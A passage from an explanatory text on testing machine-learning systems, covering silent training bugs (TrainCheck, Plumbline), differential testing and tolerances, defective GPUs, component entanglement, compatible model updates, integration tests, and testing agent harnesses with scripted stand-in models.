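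Most candidate rules hold only in some circumstances, and TrainCheck has to work out which. In the BLOOM case, the candidate rule is that two blocks of weights are equal. In the recorded run, it held for only one pair of blocks for every 38 where it failed, because most layers are divided among GPUs, so their weights differ between GPUs. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this one.

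TrainCheck instead searches for conditions that are true of all the pairs that satisfy the rule and that separate them from the pairs that violate it. In a simplified version of the BLOOM case, three conditions are true of the equal pair: neither block is part of a divided layer, the blocks are on different GPUs, and both are in GPU memory. The third is also true of the unequal pairs, so TrainCheck drops it. The finished rule requires two blocks to be equal if they are on different GPUs and neither is part of a divided layer. If no combination of conditions separates the two groups, TrainCheck discards the candidate rule because it has no way to determine when the rule applies.

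The example programs can be much smaller than the job they help to check. A run on two GPUs was enough to infer the BLOOM rule, and no example in the study used more than four GPUs or 100 training steps. The two-GPU run also used a different optimizer from the one with the bug, but the rule still applied because it concerns the weights, not how the optimizer computes them.

### Results of TrainCheck

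Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the fault first taking effect. In the reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect in the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. Detectors that looked for sudden jumps, stalled progress or other anomalies in the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two of the 20, and a tool that checks the dimensions of inputs and outputs caught one. The rules TrainCheck found violated identified the exact cause in ten of the 18 cases and something close to it in the other eight.

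TrainCheck missed two errors. In one, the software miscalculated the number of steps, so training stopped too early. Every step that ran was correct, and TrainCheck does not track ordinary variables such as a step count. The other error damaged the saved copy of the model and did not affect training.

TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs in training libraries. In one case, a user's model stopped learning after a move to several GPUs. The multi-GPU software had replaced the model's weights, but the optimizer still had the old list, as happens when an engineer replaces the last layer too late. TrainCheck reported 100 violations. Fifty-two were relevant, and most of those showed that the update function was never running. Another 26 appeared because the user's model never called ReLU, which the example program used. Someone had to read the irrelevant reports, though they were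 easy to dismiss as a group.

TrainCheck's false-positive rate on 63 programs with no known bugs was below 2% when it had learned its rules from five or six similar programs, and below 5% when it had learned them from two or three. The checks typically slowed training by less than 2%, although very small models took up to 1.6 times as long per step.

How many errors TrainCheck catches depends on which example programs its rules come from. Of the errors it can detect at all, rules from two earlier runs of the same program with different settings caught 91%, while rules from five randomly chosen tutorials caught 76%. One of the errors was in a specialised type of layer that only one of 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials used, so a random selection of tutorials would usually have produced no rule about it.

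The retailer's classifier trains on one GPU in ten minutes, so the retailer probably doesn't need a tool like this. Its engineers could write a few invariants by hand, for example that each training step changes every trainable weight and that the gradients contain no invalid numbers.

### Exact rules and varying results

Jiang and colleagues concluded that nondeterminism is "an artifact of checking at too high of a level", though they had at first expected to need statistical rules because training is random. Two correct runs with different seeds end with different weights and accuracies, but in both, the copies of a layer stay equal and the optimizer changes the weights. Comparing accuracies may take dozens of training runs, while checking that the copies are equal can take a single step. TrainCheck reports a difference as small as 0.00000001 in one weight, which is far too small to show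 in the loss.

The claim is convincing for errors that break a definite rule about how training should proceed, the only kind TrainCheck aims to detect. It does not cover poor choices that break no rule. If the retailer sets the step size ten times too high, the optimizer still updates every weight as instructed. A step size is judged by the accuracy it leads to, which varies from run to run. The same is true of too much dropout or an unsuitable loss function, both of which Jiang and colleagues found among the causes of the 88 errors they studied. BLOOM's developers also had a problem of this kind when the loss repeatedly shot up until they switched to a different 16-bit number format and clipped the gradients.

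A classifier trained on mislabelled refund requests can satisfy every invariant and still learn the wrong category. Tests can avoid nondeterminism when they check whether the code did what it should, but a retailer still needs repeated runs to find out whether the trained classifier is any good.

To save space, TrainCheck records a short code (a hash) for each block of weights instead of the weights themselves. The hashes show only whether two blocks are identical, not how much they differ, so it cannot detect weights that are gradually growing too large. It also works only on Python code and interferes with PyTorch's compiler, which many engineers use to speed up training.

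### Unit tests in machine learning projects and libraries

Few projects seem to use even simple tests. Wang and colleagues examined 9,129 open-source deep learning projects built on TensorFlow and found that 68% had no unit tests. The true share may be higher, because they counted a project as tested if it had a Python file with "test" in its name or path, and machine learning researchers often give that name to a script that measures accuracy on the test set. Among 363 projects with tests that they examined more closely, 56% had tests connected to fewer than 30% of their files.

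More than 70% of the test files in that sample covered layers or utility functions, such as code that loads or reshapes data. Loss functions, optimizers and activation functions had the fewest tests. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because most developers take these parts from an established library and see no need to test them again. That is reasonable for the library's own code, but the program that always showed a loss of zero misused a correct library function. A test of the loss on two or three made-up predictions would have exposed the mistake.

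Relying on libraries also means relying on their tests. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 fixed bugs in DeepSpeed and two similar frameworks for training and running large models on many GPUs. The most common symptoms included crashes and software that ran normally but gave wrong results. In one such case, the code that supplied training prompts kept loading the same ones. Almost half of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer, but finding the right lines can be much harder than changing them, partly because reproducing a bug may take many GPUs.

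Tools that write unit tests automatically have trouble with machine learning libraries, because most functions in them accept only arrays of particular types and dimensions. Pynguin, a standard test generator for Python, often passes invalid inputs, such as empty values, which the functions reject before doing any mathematics. Krodinger, Hajdari and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries*, gave Pynguin rules about valid inputs that earlier researchers had extracted from the libraries' documentation. On 165 modules of PyTorch and TensorFlow, average branch coverage (the share of the code's branches that the tests follow) rose from 33.4% to 38.6%. Zhan, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ATTest*, used a language-model agent that reads the code, writes tests, runs them and repairs the ones that fail. It reached 55%, compared with 41% for the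 improved Pynguin.

Higher coverage does not mean that the tests check the right thing. Zhan and colleagues show a test for a function that rescales a layer's weights. The test checks that the function returns the original layer and that two stored arrays have the right type and length, but not that the rescaled weights are correct. Pynguin also builds all its tests to pass on the current code. They can catch a later change in behaviour, but if the code already contains a bug, a test may record the wrong result as the expected one. To check the numbers, the tester needs correct answers from another source, such as a hand calculation or a trusted version of the same function.

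## When does comparison with a reference expose a bug?

Nobody can calculate the output of a network with billions of weights by hand, so testers run two implementations of the same computation on the same input and investigate any disagreement. This method is called differential testing. The second implementation is a pseudo-oracle, and testers call it a reference implementation if they have good reason to trust it.

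Suppose the retailer moves the model that drafts its replies to faster serving software. Nobody has written down the right reply to each message, but the engineers can send 1,000 messages through both the old and new software and compare the results. In a real example from *Ekka* (2026), the same model answered the same question about the cost of a food order in two programs. In Hugging Face's software, it added 15, 3 and 2 to get 20 and reached a total of $29. In a faulty version of vLLM, it worked out the same three prices, but then added 15, 15 and 15 and reached $100. There was no error message, and somebody who saw only the second answer would probably have blamed the model's arithmetic.

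Comparison with a reference can miss a fault in two ways. If both implementations contain the same fault, they agree on a wrong answer. Two correct implementations can also disagree slightly because they round differently, so the tester has to allow some difference, and a real fault may change the output by less than that.

### Choosing a tolerance

Most tests accept an output if

|output − reference| ≤ a + r × |reference|

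where a is the absolute tolerance and r the relative tolerance. For BF16 numbers, PyTorch's comparison function uses a = 0.00001 and r = 0.016 unless the tester chooses other values.

In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) examined how well this rule works for GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a GPU. With PyTorch's default tolerances, 24% of runs of correct kernels from the Liger library failed, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case the true value was about 0.00146491. The kernel returned 0.00146484, but the PyTorch reference, which calculated in the 16-bit format BF16, returned 0.0018158. The difference was about nine times the tolerance, so the more accurate kernel failed the test. Computing the reference in 64-bit arithmetic avoids this particular problem.

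Other tests are far too loose. A vLLM test set both the absolute and relative tolerances to 0.5, so if the correct value was 1, it accepted anything from 0 to 2. The test failed to detect that the kernel was reading from the wrong place in memory, partly because of these tolerances and partly because it checked only a small part of the output.

A single tolerance rarely suits all inputs. When a program adds 1,000 and −999.9, a rounding error that is tiny compared with 1,000 can be large compared with the result, 0.1. Shi found that correct implementations of one kernel needed tolerances of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125 on rows of numbers close to zero. Tolerances also tend to loosen over time. Shi estimates that in the histories of 11 kernel libraries, changes that loosened a tolerance outnumbered changes that tightened one by about 2.5 to 1.

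Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error limit for each number in the output. The tester writes a reference that specifies where the kernel rounds and to which format, and the tool calculates how much error that rounding could cause on the given input. On one GPU, it caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed rules, and it raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code. But the tester has to know where the kernel rounds, and the limits depend on assumptions about rounding that Shi tested but could not prove.

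### Deep learning libraries

Differential testing suits deep learning libraries because many of their functions exist in several versions. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) compares matching functions in seven libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. (Fuzzing means testing a program on many automatically generated inputs.) *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) compares the CPU and GPU versions of each function.

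Both use fixed tolerances. The comparison between libraries allows an absolute difference of 0.001, so a function that returns 0 instead of 0.0005 passes. For outputs around one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so even the smallest possible rounding difference would count as a disagreement.

Comparing CPU with GPU also misses any bug that affects both. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes TransFuzz, a tool that looks for such bugs. It takes a past bug report, finds functions that do similar work, and has a language model write a test for the same mistake in those functions. Each test has its own rule for what counts as wrong. TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, and a comparison of CPU and GPU could not have detected 30 of them. Twenty-three had been in the library for more than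 three years.

Many of the 31 bugs were not arithmetic errors. Seven were misleading messages, and several involved functions that set random seeds but did not work properly in compiled code. A CPU and a GPU can behave identically in such cases because they share the faulty logic. The figure of 30 out of 31 is not an estimate of how many silent bugs the comparison misses in general, because TransFuzz deliberately looks for other kinds of bug and developers may already have fixed many that earlier CPU–GPU comparisons found.

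When each function gets its own rule, some of the rules may be wrong. In one case, TransFuzz's language model took a test that a × b equals b × a and applied it to a function that returns the remainder of a division, where the order matters. A second stage, in which a language model looks for such mistakes, rejected the test.

### Compilers

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, translates a model into faster code. A tester can always run the same model uncompiled as a reference. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models give wrong outputs without raising an error. One of these bugs stopped the language model OLMo from converging in training.

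They then tried five automatic testing tools on 77 of the bugs. Together, the tools found 26, but they missed all 15 bugs in the stage where the compiler records which operations a model performs. For 11 of those 15, the tools had not generated models with the kind of code that triggers the bug, such as certain ordinary Python commands or changes to global settings.

The other four needed more than one comparison of compiled and uncompiled outputs. In one bug of this type, a model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on six successive calls. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler had reused outdated code. A test that calls each version once gets 2 from both and passes.

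Li and colleagues built AlignGuard, a tool that uses a language model to add features of past bugs to PyTorch's existing tests. It found 23 new bugs, 14 of which PyTorch's developers marked as high priority. AlignGuard still relies on ordinary comparisons of outputs, so much of the gain probably came from better inputs.

### Comparing distributed training with a single GPU

A version that runs on one GPU is a useful reference for training on many GPUs, because it needs none of the code that splits layers and combines the results. But comparing only the losses of the two versions is a slow way to find bugs. In one case, a bug in a model's first layer took more than 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to produce a 3% difference in loss.

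TTrace, a 2025 tool since renamed nnTrace, found the same bug in 54 seconds by comparing the two versions within a single step. It records the tensors (arrays of numbers) that pass between layers, the gradients and the updated weights. It gives each tensor the same name in both runs and records which part each GPU holds. It then joins the parts and compares the complete tensor with the one from the reference run. If copies that should be identical differ, as in the BLOOM-176B fault, TTrace reports a bug before making this comparison. It can also give each layer the same generated input in both runs, so that an error in one layer does not spread to the next and make its source hard to find.

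To set its tolerance, TTrace changes the reference's input by about as much as rounding would and measures how much the tensors in each layer change. If the distributed run differs from the reference by far more than this, the cause is probably a bug. In the two bugs its developers plotted, the errors were about 100 times larger than a typical rounding error. TTrace detected all 11 known bugs they had reproduced in NVIDIA's training software and found three new ones.

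The single-GPU version still shares much of its code with the distributed one. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this matters most when a training framework adds support for a new model. All the framework's settings then use the same new code, so comparing one setting with another can miss a mistake in that code.

### Plumbline's references

Amazon uses a system called Plumbline to check the training of newly released language models before its teams start long runs. Plumbline uses five kinds of reference, none of which comes from the code under test.

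| Reference | Example of a check | Allowed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Files from the model's official release | Training formats conversations as the official template does | None |
| The framework's declarations and published recipe | The installed libraries are the versions the framework asks for | None |
| Results known from a formula | An operation that combines numbers from several GPUs gives the right result on each | None |
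| An independent implementation or recalculation | One training step gives the same gradients as the model's original code | A multiple of the measured noise |
| The run's own saved state | A resumed run starts from exactly the state it saved | None |

Some checks set up the run so that a fault is easy to see. Before loading a model, Plumbline fills every weight with the value "not a number", so any weight that the loading code skips is obvious. To test the code that exports a finished model, it trains for one step with a step size of zero. The exported weights should then be identical to the original ones. When a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline plants that fault in a copy of the data, and the check passes only if it detects the planted fault.

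### The noise-floor rule

Gradients need a tolerance because the framework and the reference round differently. Plumbline takes the first few layers of the released model, trains them for one step under each supported setting, and compares the gradients with those from the model's original code, usually published by Hugging Face. The reference runs in 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU. Plumbline makes the comparison separately for each layer group, such as all the attention weights. If g is the list of gradients from the framework and g_ref the list from the reference, the relative error is

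s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squares. Plumbline calculates the same quantity for two pairs of runs that should differ only by noise. F₁ is the relative error between two identical runs of the framework's standard recipe. F₂ is the relative error between the reference in 16-bit and in 32-bit arithmetic. The layer group fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

Suppose a layer group has only two weights, with reference gradients of 3 and 4, so ‖g_ref‖ is 5. If F₁ is 0.002 and F₂ is 0.003, the limit is 0.012. A framework that returns 3.03 and 4.04 is off by 0.03 and 0.04, so s is 0.05/5, or 0.01, and the group passes. If a bug doubles the first gradient to 6, s is 3/5, or 0.6, and the group fails.

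The rule can miss a fault that affects only small gradients. Suppose the group has a third weight with a correct gradient of 0.05, and a bug sets this gradient to zero while the other two are right. The relative error is again about 0.01, so the group passes.

Wen and colleagues tested the factor of four on three models and three frameworks. Without a known defect, the standard recipe's error was at most 3.44 times the larger noise floor. In steps that had a known defect and failed the check, the error was at least 4.35 times the noise floor. The gap between these figures is narrow, and the second is weak evidence about missed faults, because a defective step failed only if its error exceeded four times the noise floor.

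### What Plumbline found

In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems in five models and three training frameworks. A coding agent ran the checks and searched for causes, and a person confirmed each problem. Thirty-two of the problems were silent. In one, the loss left out the token that ends a reply, so training did not teach the model to stop. In another, eight GPUs shared a layer, and a repeated addition made some of its gradients eight times too large. In a third, the framework stored weights in BF16, and 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same because the updates were so small that rounding erased them.

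Checks that compared one part of training with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. The agent found two more by reading the code, and checks on whole training runs found the remaining one. The order of the checks may have affected these counts, since some reference checks ran before any training. But at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run checks, so running those checks earlier would not have exposed them.

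One of the silent problems affected OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model in which some layers contain 32 alternative sub-networks called experts. When the framework loaded the model, it transposed a matrix of weights in every expert, swapping its rows and columns. The matrices were square, so their dimensions stayed the same and nothing crashed. Training started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. Giving every token the same probability would produce a loss that high only with a vocabulary of about 26 million tokens, far more than the model has, so the loaded model was doing much worse than guessing. The run still passed because the loss fell during training, and the whole-run checks tested for stable training without checking the value of the loss. The agent noticed the mistake in the loading code, and the comparison of gradients confirmed it. Comparing the starting loss with the original model's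 loss on the same text would also have exposed it.

### Defective GPUs

Correct software can still give wrong results on a faulty chip. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware changes a number without reporting an error. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 GPUs with this kind of defect from ByteDance's clusters for training language models.

The usual way to find a defective GPU is to run a synthetic test, such as multiplying large matrices repeatedly. Three such tests found only 20%, 30% and 37.5% of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Many of the faults occurred only with certain operations, number formats or ranges of values. One GPU multiplied 32-bit matrices incorrectly only when the inputs were within particular ranges, and its errors were smaller than 0.001. Testing only new GPUs would also miss most faults, since only a quarter appeared before the GPUs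 went into service and 40% appeared after about a year.

Engineers usually suspect the software first. In one case, a team restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The loss shot up in the first two runs, behaved normally in the next two, and shot up again in the fifth and sixth, but at different steps than in the first two. A software bug would usually have caused failures at a consistent point, so the team began to suspect the hardware.

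ByteDance's tool, SDCHunter, repeats the real training job instead of running a synthetic test. It returns to the last saved state, splits the GPUs in half, and trains both halves on the same data, usually for fewer than 100 steps. If their results differ, a third group of healthy machines shows which half is wrong. Training can resume within an hour without the suspect machines, while engineers replay the faulty step layer by layer to find the defective GPU. SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time of the report.

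This comparison needs no tolerance, because both halves run the same software and ByteDance fixes the order of every addition. The company always trains this way, and measured a slowdown of less than 0.01%. The comparison can't reveal software bugs, because both halves contain the same ones. It also can't identify a fault that corrupts every group in the same way, although Zheng and colleagues consider such a fault unlikely.

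SDCHunter detected all the defective GPUs in the comparison with the synthetic tests. But that comparison included only GPUs with confirmed defects, so it would have left out any defective GPU that every method missed. When the researchers planted errors, SDCHunter detected 91% of them. Some real faults are also extremely rare, and the rarest appeared in about one replay in 100 million.

### When no trusted reference exists

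A newly released model may have no second implementation to compare with. When Wen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hugging Face had not yet published code for it, so Plumbline neither passed nor failed the gradients of its layers. The team considered two substitutes. The first was the developer's code for running the finished model, which could serve as a reference for its outputs but does not calculate gradients. The second was to compare each training setting with the framework's standard recipe. A difference would suggest a fault in that setting, but agreement would not show that the new model code was right, because the recipe uses it too. Plumbline records this comparison without passing or failing the model.

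Plumbline can still compare the text with the official template, the loaded weights with the released files, and a resumed run with its saved state. Such checks were the first to find 23 of the 32 silent problems, while gradient comparison was the first to find six. But 28 of the 61 problems involved parts specific to one model, such as a new type of attention, and for a new layer the original code is often the only independent source of correct gradients. Until somebody writes a second implementation, engineers can use metamorphic relations, such as requiring that padding does not change the loss, and hand calculations for very small inputs.

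## Why can components that pass their own tests fail together?

A reference implementation can show that one component computes what it should, but a product that combines several components can get worse even though each passes its own tests. In conventional software, the usual cause is a misunderstood interface, such as when one function returns a distance in metres and the next expects feet. Learned components add another cause, because other components can come to depend on their particular mistakes.

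### A better text reader that makes the system worse

Engineers can replace next_date with any other function that returns the right dates, and the booking form that calls it will still work. The rules of the calendar are a complete contract because they fix the output for every valid input. A learned model has only a partial contract. Its documentation can specify that the output will be one of ten categories, with perhaps 95% accuracy, but it can't list the messages the model will get wrong. Any component that uses the output has to handle the particular mistakes that model makes.

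Suppose the retailer scans paper return forms. A text reader turns each scan into text, and a second component extracts the order number. The old reader makes ten errors per 100 forms, nearly always by reading a zero as the letter O. Order numbers contain only digits, so the second component has learned to turn O back into 0, and it corrects nine of the ten errors. The retailer then buys a reader that makes five errors per 100 forms. The new reader confuses 1 with 7, and the second component corrects none of these errors because both are digits.

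| | Reader's errors per 100 forms | Errors the next component corrects | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reader | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| New reader | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The new reader makes half as many errors as the old one, but the system as a whole makes five times as many errors as before. The second component still passes its own tests because its test inputs came from the old reader. To find the problem, an engineer has to run the new reader and the second component together on forms whose correct order numbers are already known.

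Retraining the second component on the new reader's output helps only if the new errors follow a pattern it can recognise. Nothing in a string of digits shows that a 7 should be a 1, so the component would need more information, such as a list of existing orders. The retailer should keep the old reader until the component has that information.

### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this kind of dependence entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle applies even within a single model. If the values of one input change, retraining may give all the other inputs different weights, and adding or removing an input can do the same. The paper extends the principle to training settings, sampling methods and the choice of data. The phrase is an exaggeration,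 since many changes have no noticeable effect, but an engineer usually can't tell in advance which changes will have one.

The text reader is a short version of what "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls a correction cascade. A team has a model for one task and needs it for a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to correct the first one's output, and later perhaps a third to correct the second's. Eventually, improving any one of the models may make the whole system worse. The paper suggests either training the original model to handle both tasks, with extra inputs that distinguish them, or building a separate model for the new task.

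Voting systems have a similar weakness. Suppose three spam filters vote, each is wrong on 10% of messages, and their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong on 2.8% of messages. If an engineer replaces the first filter with one that is wrong on only 8%, but the second filter is also wrong on all of those messages, the majority's error rate rises to 8.2%.

A model can depend on another team's mistakes too. If an input was badly calibrated during training, the model has probably adjusted to it, and an unannounced correction will make its predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues give another example, in which a company changes its product numbering and gives a model both the old and the new numbers. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products. The person who makes such a change may not know the model exists.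 A team can protect itself by using a frozen copy of the data until it has tested the new version, but the copy goes out of date and somebody has to maintain it.

Sculley and colleagues argue from experience at Google and don't measure how often any of this happens. Later authors have mostly repeated the principle. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (Shivashankar, Al Hajj and Martini, 2025), a review of 124 papers, restates it and lists 13 maintenance problems in which one stage of development affects another.

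### Correcting one component of a captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues measured the effect of improving single components in a system that wrote captions for photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for the objects and activities in the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned the words into 500 possible captions. A third component chose the caption that best matched the picture.

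The researchers paid people to correct the output of one component, fed the corrected output back into the system, and asked people to judge the final captions. This let them estimate how much a better component would help without building one. The table shows the results for 1,000 pictures.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detected objects | 69.1% |
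| Detected activities | 57.1% |
| Detected objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
| The choice of the final caption | 73.6% |
| Everything | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, whether or not the objects were also corrected. The differences were only seven and eleven pictures, so they may be due to chance. Individual pictures show more clearly how a correction can make a caption worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When people removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

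The system's designers had expected a better detector to help most, but correcting the final choice helped more. On average, though, the components interacted less than in the teddy bear example. Correcting the three components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, while correcting all three together gained 29.1.

These corrections imitate a nearly perfect component, but a real replacement would make its own mistakes, as the new text reader did. The method works for any system whose intermediate outputs people can read and correct, although the captioning system is long out of date. The full set of corrections and judgments cost $1,850, far less than improving the wrong component would.

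### Model updates and the people who use them

People also adapt to a model's mistakes. A clerk who has worked with the retailer's classifier for a year may know that the label "refunds" is nearly always right and that "technical faults" needs checking. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when an update makes such knowledge wrong.

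In one experiment, paid workers played a game with 150 rounds. In each round, an AI assistant called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time, judged whether an object was defective. A player who accepted the judgment won 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A player could instead have the correct answer computed, but earned nothing for that round. Accepting every judgment also earned nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for instance on blue squares.

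Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin made only the kinds of error it had made before, such as misjudging small blue squares, and these players earned more than they would have without the update. For others, it made new kinds of error, and they earned less than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%. Some of this loss was probably temporary, because performance stabilised again as players learned the new pattern. The effect may also be weaker in ordinary work, because the penalties were high and Marvin's errors followed a simple visible rule.

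Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for updates:

C = (examples that both versions get right) / (examples that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old classifier gets 1,900 of the retailer's 2,000 daily messages right and the new one gets 1,920. If 50 of the new classifier's 80 errors are on messages that the old one got right, C is 1,850/1,900, or 97.4%. The new classifier makes 20 fewer errors overall, but staff will see 50 that the old one didn't make.

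The researchers also trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score is hard to reconcile with the formula, because it would mean the better classifier got 60% of the cases the old one got right wrong. Elsewhere the researchers say a score of zero means that all the errors are new, which fits a different formula, so the exact values deserve some caution.

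The usual training loss treats all examples alike. To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right. A moderate penalty improved compatibility and reduced performance only slightly, but a heavy one reduced performance noticeably.

A regression test can therefore count new errors separately from total errors. The test should allow some new errors, because retraining the same code with a different random seed also produces them. The retailer could count the new errors between two runs that differ only in their seed, and investigate any update that causes many more.

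### What an integration test checks

An integration test of a machine learning system runs the whole sequence from raw data to served predictions. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists the stages as assembling the training data, computing the model's inputs, training, checking the model and deploying it to the serving system. An automated test should confirm that data and code pass through every stage and that the model performs well. Full training takes too long to repeat after every change, so Breck and colleagues recommend a fast version of the test with less data or a simpler model, and a slower version that is closer to production.

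For the retailer, the fast version might train on 2,000 old messages, load the resulting file into the serving program, send 100 messages through it, and check which queue each one reaches. The accuracy threshold would have to be loose, but the test would still reveal if the training and serving programs numbered the categories differently, which tests of either program alone would miss. It could also catch a serving program too old to load the model. In an example from Breck and colleagues, engineers replace an operation in the training library with a more efficient one, and an older server that lacks the new operation cannot load the model.

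Breck and colleagues recommend two checks before a finished model goes into service. One compares it with the previous version under a tight threshold, to catch sudden drops in quality. The other compares it with a set of validation data under a looser threshold, to catch slow decline. If the retailer only required each version to be within half a point of the last, accuracy could fall by five points over ten versions without any version failing the check.

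Training code and serving code often compute the same input in different ways, because training code has to be flexible and serving code has to be fast. If the results differ, the model receives inputs in service that differ from those it learned from. For example, the serving code might keep capital letters that the training code removes. This fault is called training/serving skew, and it deserves its own test. To detect it, engineers log a sample of live inputs as the serving code computed them and compare these with what the training code computes for the same messages. The values should be identical, so the test needs no statistics or labels.

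When engineers cannot match individual messages, they can compare summaries such as the average, the range and the share of missing values. This is a weaker test. If a bug gave every message the length of the message after it, the average length would hardly change.

Breck and colleagues score a team on their 28 checks, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for each check it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for each one that runs automatically. The final score is the lowest of the four subtotals, so a team with 6, 5 and 4 points in three areas and none in the fourth scores zero.

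Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no check had been adopted by more than 80% of them. Integration tests were much less common than most of the other checks. They often covered serving but left out training, partly because training was a loose set of scripts and manual steps. Breck and colleagues call the test for training/serving skew "perhaps the most important and least implemented", although this fault had caused production problems for many teams. Some teams instead expected the team that supplied their data, or the team that ran the larger service, to notice any problem. Either team could easily miss a fault that harmed only the smaller system.

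These interviews are almost ten years old and come from one company. Later studies mostly measure testing in general. *Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020) reports low adoption of the two testing practices it covered. Practitioners quoted in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) blame the computing resources required, unstable results and the experimental nature of much of the code. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found a similar gap in research, with plenty of work on testing a model by itself but little on testing it inside a larger system or after deployment.

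### Recorded images and simulated driving

Testing a model in isolation is even less informative when the model influences its own later inputs, as a network that steers a car does. An offline test compares the network's steering with a person's, using images recorded while the person drove. In a simulator, the network itself drives, so each decision changes the next image.

Suppose two networks both get the car's direction wrong by one degree on every recorded image, so an offline test that averages the size of the errors gives them the same score. The first network's errors alternate between left and right, so the car stays near the middle of the lane. The second always errs to the left, and after 100 metres the car is about 1.7 metres off course.

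The second network might still steer back once it sees the edge of the lane. The recorded images cannot show whether it would, because the human driver stayed in the middle. Offline tests can therefore also make a network look worse than it is. DeepXplore's driving network turned towards the guardrail on one darkened image, but a single bad decision may do no harm if the network corrects it on the next image.

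Simulators produce images that differ from those of a real camera, and small differences in timing can make the same scenario end in a collision on one run but not the next. If a scenario ends in a collision in 20% of runs, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and ten independent runs still have an 11% chance of missing it. When a collision does occur, the tester has to work out whether the driving software or the simulator was at fault.

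### Replacing the language model with a stand-in

An agent's actions also change what it sees next. If the retailer's customer-service agent cancels the wrong order, every later step starts from that mistake. Even a small error rate matters over a long task. Huo and colleagues note that agents fixing software problems often take more than 40 steps. If each step independently goes right 99% of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it completes a 40-step task only about 67% of the time.

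The program around the language model, often called the harness, builds the prompts, runs the tools that the model calls, and enforces limits. Developers can test much of it like ordinary code by replacing the model with a mock that returns responses written in advance. The documentation for LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, recommends mocks for unit tests, real network calls for integration tests, and separate evaluations of the agent's sequence of actions.

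Suppose refunds above $50 need a manager's approval. A tester can script the stand-in to request an $80 refund and check that the harness holds it back. The test is fast and exact, and it covers a request that the real model might make once in a thousand runs. A stand-in can also produce malformed responses. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example program that looks up each tool by the name the model gives. The lookup fails if the model misspells the name, and a test with a scripted misspelling would reveal this.

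The $80 test doesn't measure how often the real model asks for refunds it shouldn't. If an engineer accidentally deletes the refund rules from the prompt, the stand-in returns the same response and the test still passes. tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, argues that agents make their decisions inside the model, so a test without the model leaves them out. Checking the prompt's text alone catches formatting errors but does not show whether the prompt has the intended effect.

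*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) is more positive about stand-ins. It combines them with recorded traces and automatic assertions, and reports faster diagnosis and higher test coverage in its case studies, but it did not quantify either benefit. The two views are compatible, because the blog is about the model's decisions and the paper is mainly about the code around them. Tests with stand-ins can still miss failures, as the second component's tests did in the text-reader example because they used only the old reader's output. If a tester always scripts tidy responses, the harness may pass every test and then fail when the real model puts an apology before its answer.

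### Recording and replaying a run

A developer can record a real run and replay it later instead of writing responses by hand. What the replay can verify depends on which parts are recorded and which are live.

| Language model | Tools | What the test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | Whether a change to the harness alters this run |
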